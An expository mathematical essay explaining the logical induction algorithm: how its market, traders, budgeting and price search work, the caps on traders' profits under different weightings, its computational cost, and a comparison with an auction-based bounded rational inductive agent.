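A sentence here is a statement in a formal language, such as "1 + 1 = 2" or Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If anyone can buy or sell the share at 98 cents, we can read the price as a probability of 98 per cent. Every day, the market sets prices between 0 and 1 dollar for finitely many sentences and prices all others at 0.

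Proofs come from a deductive process, a computable procedure whose list of proved sentences grows day by day. In the standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a common set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The market should find good prices for sentences long before their proofs arrive.

Until then, nobody knows what a collection of shares is worth. We can only calculate its value in each plausible world, which is an assignment of true and false to sentences that is propositionally consistent with everything proved so far. Such a world must follow the logical rules for "and", "or" and "not", but it may assign true to a false claim about a digit of π if nothing proved so far rules the claim out.

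Suppose someone buys ten shares of a sentence φ at 20 cents and ten of another sentence ψ at 30 cents, for a total of 5 dollars. At first, both sentences are false in some plausible world, where the buyer loses the full 5 dollars. Then the deductive process lists "φ or ψ". At least one of the sentences is true in every remaining plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars. The buyer has gained at least 5 dollars, even if no proof of φ or ψ ever appears.

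A trader is a rule that buys and sells shares each day, in amounts that depend continuously on the prices up to and including that day. For example, one trader compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", which means the same thing. If the prices are 50 and 60 cents, it buys a tenth of a share of the cheaper sentence and sells a tenth of a share of the other. This earns it 1 cent in every plausible world, whether φ is true or false. It trades less when the prices are closer, so a small price change never causes a jump in its trades. A trader is efficient if computing its strategy for day *n* takes time polynomial in *n*.

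A trader exploits the market if its possible profit is unbounded while its possible losses stay bounded, counting all days and all worlds plausible on those days. Suppose the market always sells "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader is never down more than 4.50 dollars. From then on, every share it holds is worth a full dollar, so it is up 500 dollars by day 1,000, and its profit keeps growing without limit.

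A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. Many properties follow from this, because a trader with an efficient way to spot a lasting error in the prices could make unlimited money. For example, if no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the *n*-th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as *n* grows.

### The three parts of the algorithm

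The logical induction algorithm, or LIA, sets prices that satisfy the criterion for any deductive process. It has three parts:

- Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of *b* dollars and scales down the trades so that the trader never loses more than *b* in any plausible world. If the trader's losses would have stayed below *b* anyway, Budgeter changes nothing.
- TradingFirm combines all efficient traders, each with every possible budget, into one trader. It multiplies the trades of each by a fixed weight and adds them up.
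- MarketMaker searches for prices at which TradingFirm's trades on day *n* gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars in any world.

Each day, TradingFirm computes its strategy from the earlier prices, and MarketMaker then sets that day's prices. The firm gains at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and so on, which adds up to less than 1 dollar in total.

Suppose some efficient trader exploited these prices. Its losses would be bounded, so with a large enough budget, Budgeter would leave its trades unchanged. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of the trader's unlimited profit, and the other traders could lose only a limited amount in total, so the firm would make unlimited profit too. But the firm gains less than 1 dollar, so no such trader exists.

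### Listing the traders

TradingFirm needs a list of all efficient traders, but no general procedure can determine which programs always finish in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore list pairs of a machine and a polynomial *f* that limits the machine's running time. On day *n*, TradingFirm runs the machine on input *n* for at most *f*(*n*) steps. If the machine halts in time with a valid strategy for that day, the trader follows that strategy. Otherwise, the trader makes no trade.

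Because of the clock, every pair on the list is an efficient trader. Every efficient trader is also on the list, because some polynomial limits its running time. For example, a machine that needs 5*n*² steps never trades with the clock *n*², trades from day 5 on with *n*³, and trades every day with 5*n*² or any larger clock. The same trader therefore appears on the list infinitely many times.

Trader *k* cannot trade before day *k*, so on day *n* the firm has only *n* traders to run. Missing the first *k* − 1 days changes trader *k*'s worth by a fixed finite amount, so if it would have exploited the market with those trades, it still does without them.

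The firm uses every budget because nobody knows in advance how much a trader needs to risk. The trader that buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day until the proof arrives on day 10 needs a budget of 5 dollars. With 4 dollars, it runs out of money after eight shares, and Budgeter stops it for good, so it never gains more than 4 dollars.

Trader *k* with budget *b* gets weight 2^(−*k*−*b*). The weights for trader 1 are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. Those for trader 2 add up to 1/4, and all the weights add up to 1.

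### Why the sum is finite every day

The firm's strategy is a sum over infinitely many traders and budgets, but a machine can compute it exactly. On day *n*, only the first *n* traders can make nonzero trades, so the sum over traders is finite.

A different argument makes the sum over budgets finite. A trader's amounts are built from past and present prices by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers and dividing by numbers that are at least 1. Since prices lie between 0 and 1, we can compute a number C_n larger than anything the first *n* traders could have lost by day *n* at any prices. Budgeter doesn't change a trader's trades when the budget is larger than C_n, so all these budgets lead to the same trades. Their weights for trader *k* add up to 2^(−*k*−C_n), so we can replace them with one term of that weight.

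Suppose that on day 2 neither of the two traders can have lost as much as 4 dollars, so C_2 can be 4. For each trader, the firm computes the trades with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and 4 dollars. It reduces the infinite sum to ten terms by combining each trader's budgets of 5 dollars or more into a fifth term, whose share is 1/32 + 1/64 + ... = 1/16 of the trader's total.

### A cap on each trader's profit

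The criterion requires only that no efficient trader make unlimited profit. For LIA we can calculate a limit on that profit. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state this limit, but it follows from two steps of their proof.

Let *V* be the profit of trader *k* with budget *b* by some day, in some world that is plausible on that day. The firm's own profit is 2^(−*k*−*b*) · *V* plus what all the others contribute. The others can lose at most their budgets. Over all *k*, the weights for a budget of 1 dollar add up to 1/2, those for 2 dollars to 1/4, those for 3 dollars to 1/8, and so on. The loss is therefore at most

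1 · 1/2 + 2 · 1/4 + 3 · 1/8 + 4 · 1/16 + ... = 2 dollars.

The firm's profit is at least 2^(−*k*−*b*) · *V* − 2, and MarketMaker keeps it below 1. So

*V* < 3 · 2^(*k*+*b*).

For trader 10 with a budget of 1 dollar, the cap is 3 · 2^11 = 6,144 dollars. The trader's weight is 1/2,048, so a profit of 6,144 dollars would add 3 dollars to the firm's total, enough to cover the worst possible losses of all the other traders and leave 1 dollar. For trader 1,000 with the same budget, the cap is about 6 × 10^301 dollars.

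These figures are upper bounds, and the actual profits may be far lower. The cap is calculated as if every other trader loses its entire budget and none makes similar trades, not even copies of the same trader with slower clocks. If trader 3 bets against the same error as trader 10, the error may disappear before trader 10 has earned more than a few dollars. If a trader's losses always stay below *b*, its trades are the same with every budget of *b* or more. The weights for all these budgets then add up, which halves the cap to 3,072 dollars in the example.

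A participant in the LessWrong discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* gives a similar bound for a more general forecasting method. With LIA's weights, this bound is 2 · 2^(*k*+*b*), or 4,096 dollars for trader 10 with a budget of 1 dollar. The participant describes it as something like a bound on the number of mistakes and compares it with standard guarantees in online learning, where a program learns from a stream of examples. The bound gives no information about when the mistakes happen.

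The cap comes from LIA, since the criterion sets no fixed dollar limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market that satisfies the criterion still satisfies it after we change its prices on finitely many days. We could therefore make the market lose a billion dollars to trader 10 in its first week without violating the criterion.

### The same schedules as in universal search

The cap has the same structure as the time bound for universal search. In both, each member of an infinite list gets a fixed share, the shares add up to at most 1, and the guarantee for each member is weaker by a factor of one over its share.

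| | Universal search | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| What is on the list | programs | traders, each a machine with a clock |
| What the weight scales | time on the machine | size of the trades |
| What the useless members cost | at most the remaining time | at most 2 dollars |
| What the factor multiplies | the running time of program *p* | the cap on trader *k*'s profit |
| When it ends | when the verifier accepts an answer | never |

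Trader *k*'s weights add up to 2^(−*k*), which is the share of time program *k* gets in the crude schedule SIMPLE. If the list orders traders from shortest to longest, a trader of ℓ bits, including the bits for its clock, is at about position 2^ℓ. Its cap with a budget of 1 dollar is then roughly 3 · 2^(2^ℓ + 1), which is doubly exponential in ℓ, like SIMPLE's slowdown factor.

The paper leaves the order of the list open. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the running time of LIA depends heavily on this order, and so does the cap on a trader's earnings. A trader with a budget of 1 dollar must earn less than 12 dollars at position 1, but its cap at position 100 is about 8 × 10^30 dollars. The critic in the LessWrong discussion calls the arbitrary order unsatisfying, because without a fixed order we get only results that also hold when nonsensical strategies fill the early positions.

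Levin's weights also work here. Write each pair of a machine and a clock in a prefix-free code, and give a trader of ℓ bits with budget *b* the weight 2^(−ℓ−*b*). Garrabrant and colleagues do not build LIA this way, but their proof needs only small changes:

- The sum over traders is still finite each day, because trader *k* still waits until day *k*.
- The sum over budgets works as before, because the weights still halve with each extra dollar.
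- By the Kraft inequality, the weights of all traders for a budget of *b* dollars add up to at most 2^(−*b*), so the others still lose at most 2 dollars.
- Every trader still has a positive weight, so unlimited profit for any of them would still mean unlimited profit for the firm.

The cap becomes 3 · 2^(ℓ+*b*), which is singly exponential in ℓ. The table shows both caps for a budget of 1 dollar, ignoring the few bits that the prefix-free code adds.

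| Length of the trader | Position in the list, about | Cap with weights by position | Cap with weights by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 32 | 2.6 × 10^10 dollars | 192 dollars |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 10^309 dollars | 6,144 dollars |
| 20 bits | a million | a number with about 316,000 digits | 6.3 million dollars |
| 1,000 bits | 10^301 | a number with about 3 × 10^300 digits | 6 × 10^301 dollars |

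In the LessWrong discussion, the participant who gave the bound also suggests weighting traders by program length, because simple patterns probably matter more than complicated ones. The participant is unsure whether different universal machines would then lead to similar prices. The time limits complicate the question, because translating a trader from one machine to another also changes its running time.

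Under the new weights, a 20-bit trader still joins the firm only after about a million days, and until then nothing in the firm limits its profit. If it trades at most one share a day, it can earn up to a million dollars before joining, compared with a cap of 6.3 million afterwards. We could instead admit all traders of up to *n* bits on day *n*, so that the 20-bit trader joins on day 20. But the firm would then have to run about a million traders that day, and twice as many the next.

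### Can a trader on the list fix the weights?

In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter showed that SIMPLE is slower than the better schedule SEARCH by at most a constant factor, because SEARCH is itself a program on SIMPLE's list. If this carried over to trading, the choice of weights would hardly matter. For that, the list would have to contain an efficient trader that combines many others, with weights based on their lengths. That trader's position on the list would be fixed, so LIA's crude weights would reduce its members' weights by only a constant factor.

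No efficient trader can run all efficient traders, because no single polynomial limits all their running times. Garrabrant and colleagues show how one efficient trader can run an infinite family of others, but the family must share a polynomial time limit. We could try using one such trader for each limit, such as one for traders that need about *n*² steps and another for *n*³.

Budgeting is the harder problem. To keep its own losses bounded, the combined trader must compute how much each member could lose in the worst plausible world. Suppose a member buys one share of a long sentence made up of 50 simpler ones. It can lose its money only if some plausible world makes the long sentence false. There are 2^50, or about 10^15, ways to assign true and false to the parts, and finding one that makes the sentence false is a satisfiability problem. An efficient trader that could always do this would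 show that P equals NP. LIA's Budgeter has no time limit, so it checks every case.

So Hutter's remark doesn't carry over directly, although Garrabrant and colleagues get around the obstacle for some families of traders. For example, a trader that only buys shares can lose no more than it paid, so it can keep to a budget without checking any worlds. They use such traders to prove a lower bound on LIA's prices that depends on description length. Let κ(φ) be the length of the shortest program, in a prefix-free code, that prints the sentence φ. For some constant *C* > 0, the price of every sentence φ that the axioms don't refute converges to at least *C* · 2^(−κ(φ)).

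In the proof, trader *k* buys up to *k* + 1 shares of each sentence φ, but only at prices below 2^(−κ(φ))/(*k* + 1). It therefore spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on φ and, by the Kraft inequality, at most 1 dollar on all sentences together. (No program can compute κ, so the trader uses estimates that improve with time.) If the price of an unrefuted sentence falls low enough, trader *k* eventually holds *k* + 1 shares of it, and the trader's profit is at least *k* dollars in some plausible world.

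Suppose that for every *k* some sentence became this cheap. Then a single efficient trader could include trader number *j* · 2^*j* with weight 2^(−*j*) for each *j* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For *j* = 10, this is trader 10,240 with weight 1/1,024, which contributes at least 10 dollars of profit. The combined trader would lose at most 1 dollar in total and its possible profit would have no limit, which contradicts the criterion. So for some *k* no unrefuted sentence stays that cheap, and this gives the constant *C*. In LIA, *C* depends on the combined trader's position in the list and may be extremely small.

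A similar device works for traders whose profits are certain to arrive eventually. The combined trader does a little computation each day to check whether a member's profit is already guaranteed, which may take years. Until the check finishes, the combined trader counts the member's trades as money at risk and scales down new trades to keep the total at risk bounded. Neither device covers a trader whose possible losses are limited only by subtle relations between the sentences it trades on.

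### Traders with stored answers

The cap is exponential even when traders are weighted by length, and no choice of weights can avoid this. The same counting argument that limits learned weights in universal search shows why. For *m* yes-or-no questions there are 2^*m* possible lists of answers, and for each list there is a trader that stores it in its code and bets accordingly. The weights of these traders add up to at most 1, so at least one has a weight of at most 2^(−*m*). With 30 questions there are about a billion such traders, and at least one has a weight of a billionth or less and a cap of a billion dollars or more.

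These traders resemble the programs with stored answers in Trevisan's argument, but the counting argument doesn't require the assumption that P differs from NP. It also proves less, because it concerns only the bound, and the trader with the tiny weight might never earn much.

An example that is not from the paper shows that some traders do earn exponentially large amounts. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the method works for facts outside mathematics, such as the bits of a webcam image. Suppose the deductive process reports one new bit every day, and the market has to price the sentence "tomorrow's bit is 1" using only past bits. Suppose also that, by bad luck, each bit turns out to be the value to which the market gave the lower probability.

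Among the traders with *m* stored bits, one has this sequence. It starts with 1 dollar and, whenever it has *w* dollars, trades 2*w* shares. If the price is 50 cents or less, the next bit is 1, and the trader buys. It pays at most *w* dollars and receives 2*w* the next day, so its money at least doubles. If the price is above 50 cents, the next bit is 0, and the trader sells. It receives more than *w* dollars and never has to pay out, so its money more than doubles. After *m* days it has at least 2^*m* dollars, and it could never have lost more than the 1 dollar it started with.

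Whatever prices such a market sets, there is one of the 2^*m* sequences on which a trader with that sequence in its code can make about 2^*m* dollars. So no method of setting prices from past bits, whatever weights it uses, can keep the profit of every trader of about *m* bits much below 2^*m* dollars. The cap we get by weighting traders by length is therefore about as good as possible, apart from a factor for the rest of the trader's code.

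### Wealth instead of a verifier

In logical induction, the only evidence for a trader is its profit, which, unlike a verifier's answer, may change later. A trader that has bought a million shares of an unproved sentence for 1 cent each has gained $990,000 in one plausible world and lost $10,000 in another. A later proof may rule out either world, so the firm never replaces its traders with the best one.

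Instead, successful traders gain influence by getting richer. Their weights never change, but Budgeter limits only how far a trader can fall below its starting point, so a trader may risk any guaranteed winnings as well. Suppose trader 10 starts with 1 dollar and later has a guaranteed profit of 2,047 dollars. It can then stake 2,048 dollars, which commits one dollar of the firm's money to its trades, compared with a twentieth of a cent at the start. In universal search, by contrast, someone has to raise a program's weight by hand or with a learning rule to give it more influence.

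Unlike the weights in universal search, the firm's weights do not affect running time. TradingFirm runs trader 1,000 in full every day from day 1,000 on, for as many steps as its clock allows, and then multiplies the result by a tiny number. The exponential factor therefore multiplies the money the market may lose to the trader.

The number of errors this allows depends on how the trader bets. With a budget of 1 dollar and a cap of 6,144 dollars, trader 10 can double its money at most twelve times, because a thirteenth doubling would bring it to 8,192 dollars. If it instead earns 1 cent from each error, it can profit from more than 600,000 errors before reaching the cap.

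## What one day of logical induction costs to compute

Each day, LIA runs the traders, checks what each could lose in every plausible world to keep it within its budget, and then searches for prices. We can run the traders in little more time than they themselves need. But the budget checks and the price search take time exponential in the number of sentences traded, even if the list holds only one trader.

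### Running the traders

If trader *k* has the clock *n*^*k*, then trader 20 may take 20^20 steps on day 20, about 10^26. At 10^18 steps a second, that is more than three years. But trader *k* doesn't have to start on day *k*. The firm can admit traders as slowly as we like, because missing any finite number of days is harmless.

Suppose the algorithm admits one trader on day 10, one on day 100, one on day 10,000 and so on, squaring the day number each time. We order the list so that the *j*-th trader runs for at most *n*^*j* steps on day *n*. On day one million, three traders are running, and none takes more than 10^18 steps, which is one second at 10^18 steps per second. The running time eventually exceeds every polynomial because the exponent keeps rising, but the exponent doesn't reach 5 until day 10^16.

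Polynomial time is an arbitrary choice. Garrabrant and colleagues write that linear-time traders could be used instead, though the resulting prices would have fewer good properties. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that a polynomial-time inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the *n*-th day in the series has the number 2^(2^*n*), satisfy the criterion for traders that may use exponential time. The fifth day in the series is day 4,294,967,296, but a trader that needs 2^*n* steps for the *n*-th day needs only 32 steps for it. So the cost of one day is only meaningful once we specify how much a trader may compute in it.

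The deductive process also takes time. Listing every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters means checking every string up to that length, and with a 50-symbol alphabet there are about 10^34 of them on day 20. However, LIA works with any deductive process, including one that adds a single theorem a day, so it doesn't require this search.

### What a trader could lose

Before each trade, Budgeter calculates how much money the trader has in each plausible world, which is its budget plus whatever it has won or lost so far if that world is the real one. Say the budget is 5 dollars. In one world the trader has lost 2 dollars, so it has 3 left, and today's trade would lose another 4. To stay within the budget in that world, the trade must shrink to 3/4 of its size. In another world the trader has gained 1 dollar, so it has 6, but the trade would lose 12, so it must shrink to half. Budgeter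 scales the trade by the smallest factor over all plausible worlds, which is at most 1/2 in this example.

With *S* sentences there can be 2^*S* worlds. Sentences that the deductive process has already settled don't add to this count, since they have the same value in every plausible world. But if a trader buys a share of one new, unsettled sentence every day, there are up to 2^60 worlds to check by day 60. At one world per step and 10^18 steps per second, that takes about a second. By day 85 it takes more than a year.

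The size of a loss on day *n* depends on that day's prices, which are not yet set when Budgeter runs. Budgeter therefore has to write the scaling factor as a formula in those prices instead of computing a number. The formula has a separate term for each plausible world, and this very long formula goes on to MarketMaker.

The firm does this for every whole-dollar budget up to C_*n*, an upper bound on what the first *n* traders could have lost by day *n*. C_*n* can be enormous, because a trader needs only about a thousand steps to write down an order for 10^1000 shares. The firm could avoid most of this computation by using only budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 dollars and so on, although Garrabrant and colleagues don't do this. If it gives trader *k* with budget 2^*j* the weight 2^(−*k*) · 4^(−*j*), its members can still lose at most 1 dollar in total. About 3,300 budgets then cover everything up to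 10^1000 dollars.

The worlds are harder to eliminate, because finding a plausible world in which a trader loses money is a satisfiability problem. We could skip it by assuming the worst about each sentence separately, so that everything bought turns out false and everything sold turns out true. That takes one pass through the trader's holdings, but it ignores logical relations between sentences. The earlier trader earns a certain cent by buying a tenth of a share of φ at 50 cents and selling a tenth of a share of "not not φ" at 60. Under this rule it would seem to risk 9 cents a day, and with a 1-dollar budget it would have to stop after about 11 days unless a proof settled φ. Checking plausible worlds lets traders profit from relations between undecided sentences.

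### Prices that leave nothing to gain

TradingFirm's combined strategy specifies how many shares it would buy or sell at any set of prices. MarketMaker must find prices at which those trades gain almost nothing in any world.

A firm might buy 1 − 2*p* shares of a sentence at price *p*, where a negative number means selling. It buys 0.4 shares at 30 cents and sells 0.4 at 70 cents. At 50 cents it doesn't trade, so 50 cents is a safe price. If the firm instead bought two shares at every price, 1 dollar would be safe, because a share is worth at most a dollar and the firm couldn't profit. A price is therefore safe if the firm doesn't trade at it, if it is 1 dollar and the firm buys, or if it is 0 and the firm sells.

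Garrabrant and colleagues prove that safe prices always exist. They define an adjustment that adds the number of shares the firm buys of each sentence to that sentence's price, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The adjustment leaves a set of prices unchanged exactly when they are safe. It is continuous because traders may only react continuously to prices. The possible prices form a cube with one dimension for each sentence, running from 0 to 1 dollar. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any continuous function from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, so at least one set of prices is safe.

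The theorem gives no way to find the fixed point, and repeating the adjustment may not work. For the firm that buys 1 − 2*p* shares, the adjustment changes a price of 30 cents to 70, then back to 30, and so on forever.

Bisection is an easy way to find a safe price for a single sentence, starting at 50 cents. If the firm buys, some safe price is higher, and if it sells, some safe price is lower, so each test halves the range. This method fails with several sentences because changing one price can alter the firm's trades in all the others.

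Safe prices may also be irrational, so a machine can't write them out exactly. On day *n*, MarketMaker therefore accepts any rational prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars. For example, if the firm buys 1 − 2*p*² shares at price *p*, the safe price is 1/√2, about 70.71 cents. At 70 cents, the firm buys 0.02 shares and could gain 0.6 cents. That is acceptable through day 7, when the limit is 0.78 cents, but not on day 8, when it is 0.39 cents. A price of 70.7 cents is acceptable through day 13.

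### The search for prices

MarketMaker finds such prices by brute force. It goes through the finite lists of sentences with rational prices, testing each until one passes. The search always ends because suitable prices exist.

Suppose the firm trades 20 sentences on day 20, and that it is enough to try prices in steps of 2^(−20) dollars, about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Each sentence has about 2^20 possible prices, so there are about 2^400 combinations of prices. Testing each combination in all 2^20 worlds requires about 2^420 tests, or about 3 × 10^126. At 10^18 tests a second, this would take around 10^101 years.

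The number of steps the real algorithm needs depends on how sharply the firm reacts to prices. A trader's orders must vary continuously with prices, but they can swing from buying a million shares to selling a million within a tiny fraction of a cent. The algorithm doesn't use a grid, but a grid would have to be much finer to handle such a trader.

We don't need to check all 2^20 worlds in the illustration. MarketMaker has to limit the firm's gain in every world, including inconsistent ones, and the firm gains most when everything it bought is true and everything it sold is false. We can calculate that gain sentence by sentence, but we still have to search the 2^400 combinations of prices.

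This quick test is a verifier, so universal search can be used to find prices. Replacing MarketMaker's blind search with Levin's would match the best method up to a constant factor, and the search would always halt because suitable prices always exist. The same approach doesn't work for the budgets, because one world where a trader loses 4 dollars is enough to prove that it can lose that much, but in general there is no such short proof that it can't lose more.

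Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's running time "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which MarketMaker tries rational numbers and on the order of the traders. They chose their definitions for clarity rather than speed. They list LIA's inefficient use of resources as a clear drawback and later write of its "abysmal runtime". They don't intend it for practical use, and compare it with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no machine can compute but which inspired useful methods.

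We can still say roughly how fast the time grows. If the firm trades at least *n* sentences on day *n* and each price needs *n* bits, there are at least 2^(*n*²) combinations of prices, which grows faster than *c*^*n* for any constant *c*. LIA is therefore super-exponential. Some computable functions grow so fast that no program can compute them if it has to fix the length of each loop before the loop starts. Functions that can be computed this way are called primitive recursive, and LIA is one of them as long as the deductive process and the list of traders are too. This is because we can calculate from the firm's formula how sharply its trades react to prices, and so how fine a grid is certain to contain an acceptable point, which gives the search a limit that we can compute in advance.

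### Why the traders see today's prices

MarketMaker has to search for prices because traders can make their orders depend on the day's prices. If traders had to place their orders before seeing those prices, MarketMaker could skip the search. It could set the price of everything the firm buys to 1 dollar and of everything it sells to 0, and the firm would never gain anything. But the prices would not reflect how likely sentences are to be true. A sentence with a 10 per cent chance of being true would cost a dollar one day and nothing the next, and no trader could respond, because none could make its order depend on the price.

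A trader that buys below 10 cents and sells above pushes the price to 10 cents, and it has to see the price to do this. The price and the trades therefore depend on each other. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that there might be no solution if trades did not have to vary continuously with the price. One example is a sentence asserting that its own price on day *n* is below 50 cents. If traders could buy it whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would balance their trades. With continuous traders, the price of such sentences converges to 50 cents as *n* grows.

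### Letting an oracle do the searching

We can see how much of the computation comes from the two searches by asking what would remain if they took no time. *Bounded Oracle Induction* describes a variant of LIA that uses a bounded reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that indicates whether a program prints 1 with probability above a given number *p*. The program may use random bits and consult the same oracle, but it must run within a time limit. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer.

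The variant produces a random string of bits instead of a list of prices, and the probability that a sentence is true of the string serves as that sentence's price. To produce a string, the variant usually draws a random trader and a random budget, where budget *b* has probability 2^(−*b*). The trader outputs a condition, such as "bit 3 is 1 or bit 7 is 0". The variant then draws a string from approximately its own distribution, restricted to strings that meet the condition. This makes the distribution's definition circular, and the oracle resolves the circularity much as Brouwer's theorem does for prices.

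The oracle can also decide whether a formula is satisfiable. If a formula with three variables is satisfiable, a random assignment satisfies it with probability at least 1/8, so it is enough to ask the oracle whether the probability is above 1/16. The oracle checks budgets in a similar way. A small program picks a random day and a random world and prints 1 if the trader might have overspent there, and the oracle reports whether the program can print 1.

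Let *f*(*t*) be the traders' time limit on day *t*, and *l*(*t*) the number of bits the algorithm considers. The oracle then only has to handle programs that run for

O(*l*³ + *t*³*l*² + *l* · *f* + *f* · log *f*)

steps. With *l* = *t*² and *f* = *t*³, this is about 1.3 billion steps on day 20, leaving aside the constant. *Bounded Oracle Induction* states that no trader within the time limit exploits the result, but only conjectures that it has all the good properties of logical induction. It shows that a whole weighted mixture of traders needn't cost much more than polynomial time once something else does the searching. A real machine would have to do the oracle's work itself, and that brings the searches back.

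### An auction instead of a market

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) also goes through a list of all efficient rules, but without searching for prices. Every day an agent picks one of a finite set of options, estimates its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. For example, one option might pay a remote binary digit of π and the other 0.6 for certain.

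The rules on the list are hypotheses, programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. A bounded rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, it may ignore an attractive promise only if it has good evidence that such promises are false. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the total by which the hypothesis fell short must grow without limit.

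Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with a daily auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

| Hypothesis | Promise | Wealth | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
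| C | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

A wins here, although B promises more. If the reward is 1, A's wealth rises to 1.3. If it is 0, A's wealth falls to 0.3, and C wins the next day if the promises stay the same.

Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that a run of bad luck can't exclude it permanently. On day *t*, hypothesis *i* might get 1/(*t* · *i*²) if *i* is less than *t*, and nothing otherwise. The total each hypothesis receives grows without limit, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... does, but the average amount handed out per day goes to zero.

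Both conditions follow. The agent's total overestimate is the money that winners paid and didn't get back. No hypothesis can spend more than it has, so this total can't exceed the sum of the allowances, which after a million days is at most about 24, or 0.000024 a day. Now suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often. If it stopped winning, its allowance would pile up until it could afford any promise, and it would win. So it keeps winning, and each time the agent passes over its higher promise, the hypothesis must be short of money. Since its allowance grows without limit, it can only keep running short if its losses grow without limit too.

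Under this schedule, unlikely hypotheses wait a very long time. Hypothesis 1,000 needs about 10^217,000 days to accumulate 0.5 from its allowance. If we replace 1/*t* with 1/√*t*, the conditions still hold and the wait shrinks to about 60 billion days, but the bound on average overestimation after a million days rises to about 0.003.

### Just above the hypotheses' own limit

Suppose a program can list the hypotheses, and each takes O(*g*(*t*)) time on day *t*, where *g* grows at least as fast as log *t*. Then, by Theorem 1 of Oesterheld and colleagues, some algorithm computes a bounded rational inductive agent in O(*g*(*t*) · *q*(*t*)) time, for any *q* that goes to infinity, however slowly, and can be computed in O(*g*(*t*)) time.

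The agent limits its computation in the same way as TradingFirm. A hypothesis that hasn't yet received an allowance has no wealth and can't win, so the agent doesn't need to run it. If a new hypothesis joins only when the day number gains a digit, the agent runs seven hypotheses on day one million. The factor *q* has to cover both the number of active hypotheses and the largest constant hidden in their O(*g*(*t*)) running times. Choosing the winner and updating the wealth take only a few more operations per hypothesis.

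Theorem 2 shows that some extra factor is unavoidable if, on infinitely many days, there are at least two options and the agent's estimate is below 1. Suppose an agent that covers all O(*g*(*t*)) hypotheses itself ran in O(*g*(*t*)) time. Then one of those hypotheses would run the agent, recommend an option the agent doesn't choose and promise a reward of 1. (If there is only one option, or the agent's estimate is already 1, the hypothesis promises 0.) It would outpromise the agent infinitely often, but the agent would never follow its recommendation on those days and so would never collect evidence against it. This violates the second condition.

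A similar argument works for logical induction, although neither paper gives it. If some method set prices in polynomial time for every deductive process, it could set them for the webcam whose every bit is the one the market priced as less likely. An efficient trader could then run the method itself, work out the coming bit and bet on it. The trader would earn at least 50 cents a day and never have more than 50 cents at risk. So no method that works for every deductive process can always run in polynomial time, and LIA would have to be a little slower than its traders even if its searches took no time.

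### Where LIA's expense comes from

| Part of a day's work | LIA | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Running the rules on the list | just above polynomial, if the list is slow enough | O(*g*(*t*) · *q*(*t*)) |
| Keeping track of wealth | one amount for every plausible world | one number per hypothesis |
| Settling the day's result | a search through combinations of prices | picking the highest bid |

Enumerating traders accounts only for the top row, where LIA and the auction take about the same amount of computation. A firm with one trader would need no enumeration, but if its trades involved 20 undecided sentences, LIA would still have to check about a million worlds and search for 20 prices at once. Enumeration adds to this work indirectly, because more traders bring more sentences.

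The auction can record each account as a single number because every reward arrives on the day of the decision. In LIA, a share in an unproved sentence may have no definite value for years, so the algorithm has to keep track of all the possibilities. The auction also avoids circularity because each hypothesis bids without seeing the other bids.

The auction needs no fixed point even in problems that refer to the agent itself. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an offer where the first option pays 1/2 and the second pays 1 if the agent's own program picks the first, and 0 otherwise, so an agent that takes the second option always gets nothing. An agent that knew the value of both options would prefer whichever one it wasn't going to choose. The auction uses only the reward of the option actually taken, so a hypothesis that always recommends the first option can correctly predict its reward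 of 1/2, and the agent learns to follow it almost every time.

### What the auction does not price

The tradeoff is that the agent makes an estimate only for the option it chose. It assigns no probability to Goldbach's conjecture, for example, unless someone turns the conjecture into a decision with a reward that arrives the same day. LIA assigns probabilities to a growing set of sentences that eventually includes every sentence, and the probability of one can inform the probability of another.

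The auction also wastes partial knowledge. In LIA, a trader that only compares φ with "not not φ" improves both prices without knowing whether φ is true. In the auction, however, a hypothesis must recommend a whole decision and promise a reward for it, and only one hypothesis wins. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the traders' freedom to correct one small inconsistency one of the main reasons logical induction works. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version of their criterion could make an agent's estimates coherent, as prices become in logical induction.

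The auction also protects less well against losses. LIA loses less than 1 dollar to its firm over all time, while the auction agent's total overestimation may grow forever, though ever more slowly.

LIA's broad coverage has its own drawback. Garrabrant and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to make it concentrate on sentences related to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The auction, by contrast, works only on the current decision.

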